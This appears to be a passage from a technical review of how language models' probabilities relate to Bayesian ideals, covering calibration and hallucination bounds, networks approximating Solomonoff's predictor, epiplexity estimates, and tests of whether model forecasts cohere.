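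That last result seems to conflict with the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in tuned models, but the methods differ. Nakkiran and colleagues used open questions. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as right or wrong. One of their main summary statistics is also the correlation between agreement and accuracy, which can be high even when the two are not equal.

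Frontier models still show large gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. In one condition of a 2026 audit, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in them averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on tasks involving mathematical proofs. It found average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for the three best-calibrated models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, though GPT-5.2 was off by less than 0.01 at the highest confidence level.

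Direct evidence also shows that calibration can fail on easily identified groups. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested eight families of models in more than 100 languages and found that Llama 3 was calibrated only in English. Even a small network could recognise the language of a question. But if a language makes up 1% of the training data and its forecasts are off by 0.2, correcting them lowers the average squared loss by only 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004, so training only weakly favours the correction. Researchers still add multicalibration as a separate step, as *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) does for scores that predict whether a model's answer is reliable.

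### Why calibrated models make some errors

A calibrated language model must make some false statements if its training data leave some facts undetermined. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) first made this argument, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know".

Their proof turns a text generator into a classifier. Suppose that there are V valid statements and E plausible false ones, and that the training text contains only valid statements. The classifier calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. We test it on an equal mixture of training statements and randomly chosen false ones. Then

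error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − V/E − δ,

where δ is the difference between the model's total probability for the statements above the threshold and their share of the training text.

The proof starts from twice the classifier's error rate, which equals the share of false statements above the threshold plus the share of training text below it. The model gives each false statement above the threshold a probability of more than 1/E, so the first share is at most the model's probability of producing one of them. The second share is at most the model's probability of producing anything below the threshold, plus δ. Valid statements contribute at most V/E in total to that probability, and the rest comes from false statements, which are also errors.

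A small δ is a weak form of calibration, and ordinary training should produce it. If we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor s and rescale the probabilities to total 1, the slope of the log loss at s = 1 has magnitude δ. A model with a large δ could therefore lower its loss by adjusting s alone. Having no such improvement available is the same kind of local optimality as before.

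Birthdays are a simple example, because no pattern in the data reveals a birthday the model has not seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the fraction of training examples whose fact appears only once. If that fraction is 20% and there are a billion examples, the bound is about 19% minus δ. They also give an efficient, calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to this bound.

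The theorem allows a model to make no errors. One that always answers "I don't know" makes none, but its δ is large because it does not match the training text. The theorem also allows a calibrated model to be uncertain when it is wrong. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, almost every date it produces is wrong, but repeated samples will disagree and reveal the uncertainty. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates.

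Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but common tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers only as right or wrong, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and penalising errors accordingly. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

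### Calibrated forecasters that disagree

A forecaster that always reports the base rate is calibrated too. Suppose that the chance of rain depends on the season and the wind:

| | West wind | East wind |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If all four kinds of day are equally common, it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster that always gives a 0.5 chance of rain is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster that uses only the season, giving 0.7 in winter and 0.3 in summer, is also perfectly calibrated, as is one that uses only the wind, giving 0.7 for west and 0.3 for east. On a winter day with an east wind, the season forecaster gives 0.7 and the wind forecaster gives 0.3. Both have an expected squared loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always giving 0.5 and 0.17 for giving the true probabilities.

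The same problem affects measurements of language models. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence does not help a user decide which answers to check. A more accurate model can also have the same loss as a better calibrated one. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same average squared loss, 0.103. Gemini was right more often (83% against 76%), while Claude had the lower calibration error (0.069 against 0.086).

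Multicalibration rules out more forecasters. With a test for west wind, the forecaster that uses only the season fails, because rain falls on 90% of the west-wind days to which it assigns a probability of 0.7. But a forecaster can still pass while ignoring any feature that none of the tests detects.

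## Networks trained to approximate the universal Bayesian predictor

The universal Bayesian predictor, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, eventually learns every pattern that a computer program can generate. No computer can run it exactly, but in theory a network that minimises log loss on sufficiently varied data should come close to it. Recent work examines how close real networks come and how much a small remaining gap can matter.

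### Solomonoff's predictor and its error bound

Suppose that a sequence comes from one of many possible sources, and that each source ν has a prior weight w_ν, with the weights adding up to 1. A Bayesian mixture gives a sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = sum over all sources of w_ν × ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability of x under source ν. As symbols arrive, sources that gave them a high probability gain weight, and the mixture averages the sources' predictions using the updated weights.

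For example, suppose half of all coins have two heads and the other half are fair. Before the first toss, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.75. After three heads in a row, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin has two heads, so the probability of another head is 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18, or about 0.94.

Solomonoff's mixture includes every source that a program can generate. A source whose shortest program is K bits long has a weight proportional to 2^(−K), so ten extra bits reduce the weight about a thousandfold.

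The error bound follows from the formula for ξ. If μ is the true source and w is its weight, then ξ(x) is at least w × μ(x), because w × μ(x) is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of μ, however long the sequence is. The squared error of a prediction is the squared difference between its probability and the true one, added up over the possible next symbols. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives Solomonoff's bound on the expected total of these errors over an infinite sequence as K × ln 2, or about 0.69K.

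For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total squared error is at most 693. If the symbols are bits, a prediction that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.02, so the mixture can be off by that much about 35,000 times before its predictions become nearly perfect for good. The bound does not determine when these errors occur, which is one starting point for the claim that the universal prior is "malign".

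No algorithm can compute the mixture exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more and no general method can identify them. The weights also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes every K by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large compared with the length of a short sequence.

### Why minimising log loss leads to the mixture

Suppose a developer repeatedly picks a source at random according to the prior weights, generates a sequence from it, and trains a network to predict each symbol from the ones before it. The network's expected log loss is then

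(loss of the mixture ξ) + (divergence of the network from ξ).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the network's probabilities equal the mixture's and positive otherwise. In the coin example, 17 out of every 18 sequences that begin with three heads continue with a fourth. Log loss is lowest when the forecast matches this frequency, so the best network forecasts 17/18, even though nobody programmed it with Bayes' rule or told it what kinds of coin exist.

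After training, the network's weights stay fixed, so it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it has seen so far. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review of this research by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), calls such a network an "amortized" Bayesian predictor because training does the heavy computation in advance.

The argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds the weights that do so. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and remark that the conclusion follows tautologically from them. For a broad enough mixture, even the first assumption fails if one-way functions exist. Some of the programs in the mixture are then pseudorandom generators, and no network of feasible size can match the exact mixture on their outputs, for the same reason that universal extrapolation is infeasible.

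### Training on the outputs of random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested how far this approach works in practice. They limited the programs' length, running time and output length, which makes the mixture computable. As these limits grow, the mixture converges to Solomonoff's.

Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a minimal language with seven instructions that move along a memory tape, change the value there, jump or print. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Most random programs print nothing interesting, so they favoured certain sequences of instructions, which made interesting programs 137 times as common. They proved that sampling with this kind of bias still gives Solomonoff's mixture in the limit, for some other programming language, if every finite string of instructions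 keeps a positive probability and that probability shrinks to zero as the string gets longer.

Two other kinds of data served for comparison. The first came from random sources in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. An algorithm called Context Tree Weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture for these sources. The second came from 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

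The networks were transformers and four kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. The recurrent networks included LSTMs, which are designed to retain information for longer, and networks with an additional stack or tape. Each kind came in three sizes, and every network trained on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols.

On the bit sequences, the largest transformers matched the exact Bayesian predictor and the largest LSTMs came close. Even on a single sequence, the transformer's predictions were nearly identical to the exact ones. The largest transformer was clearly the best on the 15 tasks.

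Nobody can compute the ideal predictor's exact loss on the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on it, calculated from the program that had produced each sequence after removing redundant instructions. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, although they never saw the programs. But the limit counts only one program for each sequence, and many programs can print the same sequence. The ideal loss may therefore be much lower, and the comparison does not show how close the networks came to it. Transformers trained on the random programs also did slightly better than random guessing on the 15 tasks, which they had not been trained on.

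When the test sequences had 1,024 symbols, four times as many as in training, the LSTMs got somewhat worse and the transformers failed badly. Context Tree Weighting works equally well at any length. The transformers probably failed because they received a fixed code for each position in the sequence and had never seen the codes for positions after 256. Genewein and colleagues give this explanation, as do Young and Witbrock (2024) in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*.

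The training loss does not cover longer sequences, so even a network with the lowest possible loss could make any predictions on them. Genewein and colleagues conclude that outside the training distribution, a network's behaviour depends on its architecture and not on Bayesian theory.

### From random programs to language models

Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to language models. Text, code and mathematics come from a huge variety of processes, so they suggest treating the models' training data as a heavily biased but roughly universal mixture.

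Their evidence at this scale comes mostly from data compression. Any predictor can serve as a lossless compressor that uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a symbol it gave probability p. Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size and audio to 21.0%. The standard image format PNG reached 61.7%, and the audio format FLAC reached 30.3%. These figures exclude the size of the model, which is far larger than the gigabyte of test data. Networks with up to 20 million parameters can beat standard compressors even when their parameters are counted, but only on the kinds of data they trained on.

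Good compression is weak evidence that a network resembles Solomonoff's mixture in particular. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that any sufficiently general predictor would exploit visible statistical regularities, so a low loss does not establish that a model weights programs by 2^(−length). Young and Witbrock propose that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method, but they also consider the alternative that transformers are mixtures of much simpler machines, such as automata with a fixed number of states.

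Genewein and colleagues divide a network's loss on a given source into the loss due to the source's randomness, the extra loss of the universal predictor, and the gap between that predictor and the network. Their formula measures this gap on sequences drawn from the whole mixture, but the loss on a particular source depends on the gap on that source's sequences, which can be much larger if the source is rare in the mixture.

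### Nearly optimal on average, badly wrong on a rare source

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how large the error on a single source can be. Let η be the number of bits by which a predictor's expected log loss, added up over a whole training sequence, exceeds that of the exact mixture. For a source of prior weight w, the predictor's expected total squared error is at most

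1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w),

with the constant rounded up. The first term is of the same order as the exact mixture's own error bound. The second arises because only a fraction w of training sequences come from this source, so an extra loss of η/w on it adds only η to the average.

Suppose that w = 2^(−20), or about one in a million, and η = 0.01. Then log₂(1/w) is 20, while η/w is about 10,500.

Li and Teng construct a bad predictor to show that an error of this order can occur. In a simple case, one source always prints the same sequence, and no other source prints the same opening. The opening therefore appears in one training sequence in 2^20, and after it the exact mixture gives every later bit of the sequence a probability of 1. The bad predictor matches the exact mixture except after this opening, where it gives each of the next N bits a probability of 1/2.

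Each changed prediction adds one bit of log loss, but only in one sequence out of 2^20, so N changed predictions raise the average loss by N/2^20 bits. With N = 10,485, that is just under 0.01 bits. On the rare source, each changed prediction has a squared error of (1 − 1/2)² + (0 − 1/2)² = 1/2, and these errors add up to about 5,240. The exact mixture's total squared error on this source is at most 14.

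In Solomonoff's mixture, other sources always assign some probability to the opening too. Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many sources, the mixture still gives some opening a probability within a constant factor of the source's weight. For these sources, the worst-case error therefore grows in proportion to η × 2^K, however small η is.

The excess error is much smaller when averaged over sources according to their prior weights. It is then at most η × ln 2, or 0.007 in the example, where the bad predictor's 5,240 on the rare source adds only about 0.005 to the average. At any point in a sequence, the exact mixture's prediction is the weighted average of the sources' predictions. The mean squared distance from a set of numbers to any value is their variance plus the squared distance from their average to that value. Replacing the mixture with another predictor therefore raises the average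 error by exactly the squared distance between the two predictors' predictions.

These totals are for whole sequences. A network whose loss is 0.01 bits per token above the optimum has an η of 10 over 1,000 tokens. Averaged over sources, its squared error exceeds the exact mixture's by at most 0.007 per token. But for a source of weight 2^(−20), the bound is above 10 million. The total squared error of 1,000 predictions can never exceed 2,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this network's predictions for that source.

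Li and Teng's distribution-shift theorem covers cases in between. Suppose that the test weights differ from the training weights, but that no source's test weight is more than C times its training weight. Compared with the exact mixture for the test weights, the average excess error is at most

ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

With C = 1 this is the average-case result, and with C = 1/w it covers a single source. If the test uses only a family of tasks that makes up 0.1% of the training data, C is 1,000, and with η = 0.01 the bound is about 28. The bound depends on the family's total weight, so the individual tasks can be much rarer. If the developer raises the family's share to 10% and training still achieves the same η, the bound falls to about 3. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add data on important but rare kinds of task. They also suggest training on the worst category's excess loss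 instead of the average.

Changing the programming language is also a shift of this kind. If the new language changes program lengths by up to 10 bits, C can be as large as 4^10, or about a million.

The theorems take η as given. For networks trained on a finite number of sequences, Li and Teng divide the average excess error into a part due to limits on what the network can represent, a part due to imperfect optimisation, and a part that shrinks exponentially with the number of sequences. They do not show how far gradient descent reduces the optimisation part. The result also assumes that test sequences are as long as training sequences, so it does not cover the kind of test the transformers failed.

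### Epiplexity

Solomonoff's predictor has no time limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of the structure in data that depends on the best program within a time limit, and estimates that measure by training networks.

Take a random dataset X and a time limit T. The candidates are all programs that represent a probability distribution and can, within T steps, both generate a dataset from it and calculate the probability of a given dataset. The best program is the one with the lowest total of

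(length of the program in bits) + (expected log loss of the program on X in bits).

The first part is the *epiplexity* of X, short for "epistemic complexity", and the second is its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that the program has to contain, while time-bounded entropy measures what the program still can't predict. A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity and a million bits of entropy. A simple repeating pattern has little of either.

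Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator with a random seed is almost purely random to polynomial-time programs. If the generator stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits, the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits, though an observer with unlimited time would find only 128. They also prove that if one-way functions exist, some datasets of n bits have an epiplexity of at least order log n. The proof does not identify any such dataset, and log₂ n is only about 30 for a billion bits.

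### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only trained networks. They describe each network by the training run that produced it, because writing out all the weights would greatly overstate the information in a large network trained on little data.

The simpler of the two methods is called *prequential coding*. A sender encodes each training example with the current network, using a number of bits equal to the network's log loss on that example, and then trains the network on it. The receiver decodes the example and takes the same training step, so both end up with the same network. The full message therefore encodes both the data and the final network. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the data with the final network leaves an estimate of the bits needed for the network alone, which is the area between the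 loss curve and the final loss. If the loss over a billion tokens averages 0.5 bits above its final value, the estimate is 500 million bits, or about 60 megabytes.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method isn't rigorous. The difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound, and they don't show that a program of this length would run within the time limit. Their second method, *requential coding*, avoids both problems. It trains a "student" network on examples sampled from a "teacher" network. Sender and receiver can share random samples, so encoding each example takes only about as many bits as the KL divergence between the two networks. This gives an explicit description of the student with a known running time. Requential coding usually takes 2 to 10 times as much computation as the prequential method. The prequential estimates are typically several times larger,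 but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

For each computing budget, Finzi and colleagues looked for the network size and amount of training that gave the shortest total description. They applied this method to cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The networks received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

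| Rule | Estimated time-bounded entropy | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (periodic patterns) | low | low |
| 30 (chaotic patterns) | high | low |
| 54 (complex patterns) | medium | high |

The order of the data also matters. Chess records that gave the final position before the moves were harder to predict than records in the usual order, and their estimated epiplexity was higher. Networks trained on these reordered records solved chess puzzles about as well as networks trained on the usual order, but were better at judging who was ahead. Among natural datasets, text had the highest estimated epiplexity and images had the lowest, with more than 99% of the information in the image data counted as random. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this ranking helps explain why training on text transfers to so many other tasks.

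They caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task. In *Compositional Objectives* (2026), Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian study an approximation of epiplexity that takes less compute and can serve as a training objective. They prove that two representations of the same data can get identical scores even though one allows perfect classification and the other allows classification no better than chance.

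### When the trained network is not the best program

A trained network can be far from the best program. If its description is explicit and it runs within the time limit, its total description length is an upper bound on the best program's total. But each of the two parts of the network's total can be higher or lower than the corresponding part for the best program.

A few lines of ordinary code can apply any of the three cellular automaton rules 48 times to 64 cells and so predict every final row exactly. This takes 3,072 cell updates per example, far less work than running a typical network. By the literal definition, then, all three rules have almost no time-bounded entropy and very little epiplexity, given the starting rows. Rule 30 is random and rule 54 is richly structured relative to the networks that Finzi and colleagues trained, not to the best program within the time limit.

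In another of their experiments, training did find a short program. For networks that predicted the result of rule 54 directly, estimated epiplexity at first rose with the computing budget, presumably because they learned more of the moving patterns the rule produces. Above a certain budget, networks that worked through the intermediate rows gave a shorter total description, and the estimate dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the simple rule itself.

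The estimate of epiplexity can also be too low. Suppose a pseudorandom function with a fixed 128-bit key generates a million labels, and the function's code takes 10,000 bits. A program of 10,128 bits then predicts every label from its input. A network trained on these labels would not learn to predict them, so the estimated epiplexity would be about zero and the estimated entropy would be a million bits.

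*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as an in-principle quantity that does not depend on how learning is carried out. That is true of the definition, but estimates of epiplexity depend on the architecture and the training method. Finzi and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could restrict the definition to models a given training procedure can reach, and their measurements fit that version better. For text, nobody knows how much shorter the best program's description would be, so the estimates are evidence about how much structure networks of a certain kind absorb from text.

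## Tests of whether language models' probabilities cohere

The reasoners in these theorems have definite probabilities, which mathematicians can compare in a proof with the truth or with each other. But a language model produces text, so researchers have to decide which numbers to treat as its beliefs. They can then test whether those numbers are consistent with each other, as a Bayesian's would be, even when nobody knows the right answers.

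### Where a model's beliefs might be

One candidate for a language model's probability is its output distribution, such as the probability it gives to "yes" as its next token. Another is its stated confidence, the number it writes when someone asks how likely an event is. Researchers can also fit a probe, usually a linear formula, to recover some quantity from the model's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce as it reads a text.

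These candidates can disagree, partly because next-token probabilities are predictions about text. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that perfect predictions of text can contradict each other as beliefs about the world. Suppose half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, and that 80% of those who assert it write formally while 80% of those who deny it write informally. The model with the lowest possible log loss then gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal text and 0.2 in an informal one. Someone who bought a share in the claim at 0.2 and sold one at 0.8 would gain 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. More data would not change this, because both numbers are correct predictions of what an author will write.

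A model's stated confidence is generated text, and it can depend on irrelevant details of the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence rose when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, and it detects only what the researchers chose to look for.

### Feeding a forecaster its own predictions

Suppose a Bayesian considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely and sees 3 heads in 4 tosses. Its probability of heads on the next toss is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. It now makes up a fifth toss by sampling from its own forecast. With probability 2/3 the made-up toss is heads, and the forecast for the following toss rises to 5/7. With probability 1/3 it is tails, and the forecast falls to 4/7. The average is

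2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3.

Made-up tosses contain no information about the coin, so they can't change the forecast on average, however many there are. This is called the martingale property.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this property to test models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, as well as Llama 2 and Mistral. They gave each model 50 tosses of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, let it continue the sequence, and compared its drift with the range expected from a Bayesian. Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range, but GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. Failures were more common over 100 tosses. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) is not Bayesian.

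Small errors accumulate in long runs. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss will go wrong at least once in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and in 63% of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short runs.

Their conclusion also assumes a Bayesian for whom the order of the tosses doesn't matter. A language model's next-token probabilities multiply into a single distribution over whole texts. If we average the model's forecasts for toss 100 over its own samples, we therefore get the probability of heads on toss 100 under that distribution. The model fails the test when this differs from the probability of heads on toss 51. A Bayesian can fail too if its prior includes sources for which order matters, as Solomonoff's mixture does. After heads, tails, heads, tails, such a Bayesian may expect heads next and tails after that. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for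 In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that a language model's output depends on the position of the tokens, which is incompatible with ignoring order. A failed test therefore rules out only a Bayesian who treats the tosses as interchangeable, which is the right way to treat a coin.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in one output, and calculated the exact probability of each option before each answer. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

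The settled probabilities were not necessarily better. On common-sense questions, they favoured the right option only 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered once in the usual way. Starting with five of the model's usual answers in the prompt greatly reduced drift and returned accuracy to 78%, but the calibration error was 0.197, compared with 0.107 for a single answer. Adding extra training against drift lowered the error to 0.067. On another set of questions, this combination was worse calibrated than the same training with only one answer in the prompt. Kim and colleagues conclude that removing drift makes a model more consistent with itself but does not guarantee calibration.

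Likewise, a Bayesian cannot expect further reasoning to raise its probability for a claim. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a second model read a model's reasoning and rate how strongly it favoured a claim at the beginning and at the end. They used this "expressed belief" because they consider measuring internal belief an open problem. Their score is the slope of the line that best predicts the change in rating, given the initial rating. With a slope of 0.1, the average change is 0.06 higher for claims that start at 0.8 than for claims that start at 0.2.

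He et al. tested models on forecasting questions, debates from an online forum and decisions on conference papers. The models commonly moved further towards the side they had started on. Good reasoning could also produce this pattern if the first guesses were too cautious. For example, if 90% of the claims that a model initially gives a probability of 0.7 are true, good reasoning should raise their probability. But forecasts were less accurate where the tendency was stronger, which suggests that the models were entrenching their first opinion.

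A related test checks whether updates follow Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures the correlation between the changes in a model's log-odds and the changes the rule requires, given the model's own probabilities for the evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies this measure separately to stated beliefs and to beliefs decoded by a probe. Because correlation ignores scale, a model that always makes half the required change gets a perfect score.

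### Posteriors in a model's activations

A probe needs a known target, which artificial data can provide. In a hidden Markov process, a system moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle can calculate the posterior, which is the probability of each position given the symbols so far.

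If the observer has seen 0 and then 1, the next bit must be the random one, and the bit after that must be 0. If the observer has seen 1 and then 0, the next bit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, and the bit after that has a one-in-four chance of being 0. An ideal observer distinguishes these two situations, even though the forecast for the next bit is the same in both.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two more complicated processes. For one, the possible posteriors form a fractal pattern, and a linear probe recovered this pattern from the 64 activations at the end of the network. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which posterior belonged to which input. The other process has 36 distinct posteriors, many with the same next-symbol forecast. The distances between the posteriors decoded from the network matched the distances between the true posteriors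 with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched the distances between next-symbol forecasts with an R² of only 0.31.

Those networks had trained on the process itself. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found similar representations in six existing language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model read 20,000 symbols from each of 40 processes, 30 of which were new designs. Probes at each model's best layer recovered the posterior with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

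The models' outputs reflected this information imperfectly. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were typically about as accurate as those of a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols. For most combinations of model and process, a decoder that Balcells and colleagues trained on the activations made better forecasts than the model's own output. Testing only the output can therefore underestimate what a model has inferred.

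Balcells and colleagues also replaced the activations at the last ten positions with those for a different posterior. When they did this in later layers, the output moved towards the forecast that the new posterior implied, whereas a random posterior had no such effect. The model therefore uses at least part of what the probe finds, but it may use only the part that determines the next symbol, since the experiment did not establish whether the rest affects later predictions. Probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences with only short-range patterns, so a high R² is weak evidence unless it is compared with scores on such sequences. For a question such as who will win an election, nobody can calculate the ideal posterior, so this kind of probe has no target.

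### Pricing a contradiction

On real questions, researchers can at least check whether a model's answers contradict each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning. The trader may change both probabilities, and on each question earns the logarithm of the new probability of what actually happened, minus the logarithm of the old one.

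The best choice is to change 50% to about 45% and 60% to about 55%. If the candidate wins, the trader loses 0.107 on the first question and gains 0.117 on the second. If the candidate loses, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is about 0.010 either way. In general, for probabilities p and q of an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

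The formula penalises contradictions more heavily when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but these probabilities allow a profit of 0.057.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks, covering paraphrases, combinations of events and conditional probabilities. On questions from forecasting websites, the forecasts of OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, allowed a profit of at least 0.01 on 58% of pairs of opposites and 56% of paraphrases. Models with fewer contradictions generally made more accurate forecasts, but the relationship varied with the check and the source of the questions. For conditional probabilities, the correlation between contradictions and squared loss was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For pairs of opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, respectively.

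Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate conversations, they asked for the probabilities of 14 events involving a stock's next-day return. They calculated the largest profit that a set of bets could guarantee per dollar of total stakes.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. A trader can stake a third of a dollar on each of the three events, buying the two narrower ones and selling the wider one, and gain (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011, whatever the return is. The smallest repair is the same size, because moving each of the three probabilities by 0.011 makes them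 consistent.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Average squared loss varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B in more detail. Questions that linked the returns of two stocks increased the average profit by another 0.002. So did some irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions. When all 14 questions were in one prompt, however, the model's answers were almost perfectly coherent.

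### Accuracy without coherence

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* calls the outcome a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on different questions, comparing models with superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding forecasting record.

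A forecaster can score well on separate questions even if its answers contradict each other, but every contradiction reduces its accuracy somewhat. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite, the total squared loss is 0.61 if the event happens and 0.41 if it does not. Changing the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers these totals to 0.605 and 0.405. Dragonevskiy extends a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues that generalises this example. Replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent set lowers the total squared loss in every possible outcome, by at least the squared distance between the two sets.

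An incoherent forecaster that can make this repair within its limits is therefore never optimal over the whole set of questions. But the guaranteed gain in the example is only 0.0025 per question, which helps explain why models that differ greatly in coherence can have similar accuracy.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, measured how much incoherence added to the error of a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. The forecaster's average squared loss was 0.152. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should sum to 1, but the sums were off by a root-mean-square gap of about 0.22. Averaging the event's probability with one minus its opposite's would lower the mean loss over both phrasings by a quarter of the mean squared gap, or about 0.012.

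Yuan and colleagues compared several repairs, using questions they had generated that were logically related to the original ones:

| Method | Change in squared loss on the original questions | Contradictions between an event and narrower or broader ones |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten answers to the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% |
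| Language model trained to reconcile forecasts | −9.3% | −83% |

Moving to the nearest coherent set can make a good forecast worse while improving a bad one, since the theorem guarantees only that the total error falls. The trained model could do better because it read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions. Without that reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

A forecaster can be coherent but inaccurate. For example, one that always answers 50% passes the checks for opposites and paraphrases. When Dragonevskiy trained a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid contradictions, it became almost perfectly coherent but gave probabilities near 0% or 100% on most questions. Training for accuracy may be a safer way to improve both coherence and accuracy. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes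 reduced contradictions without targeting them.

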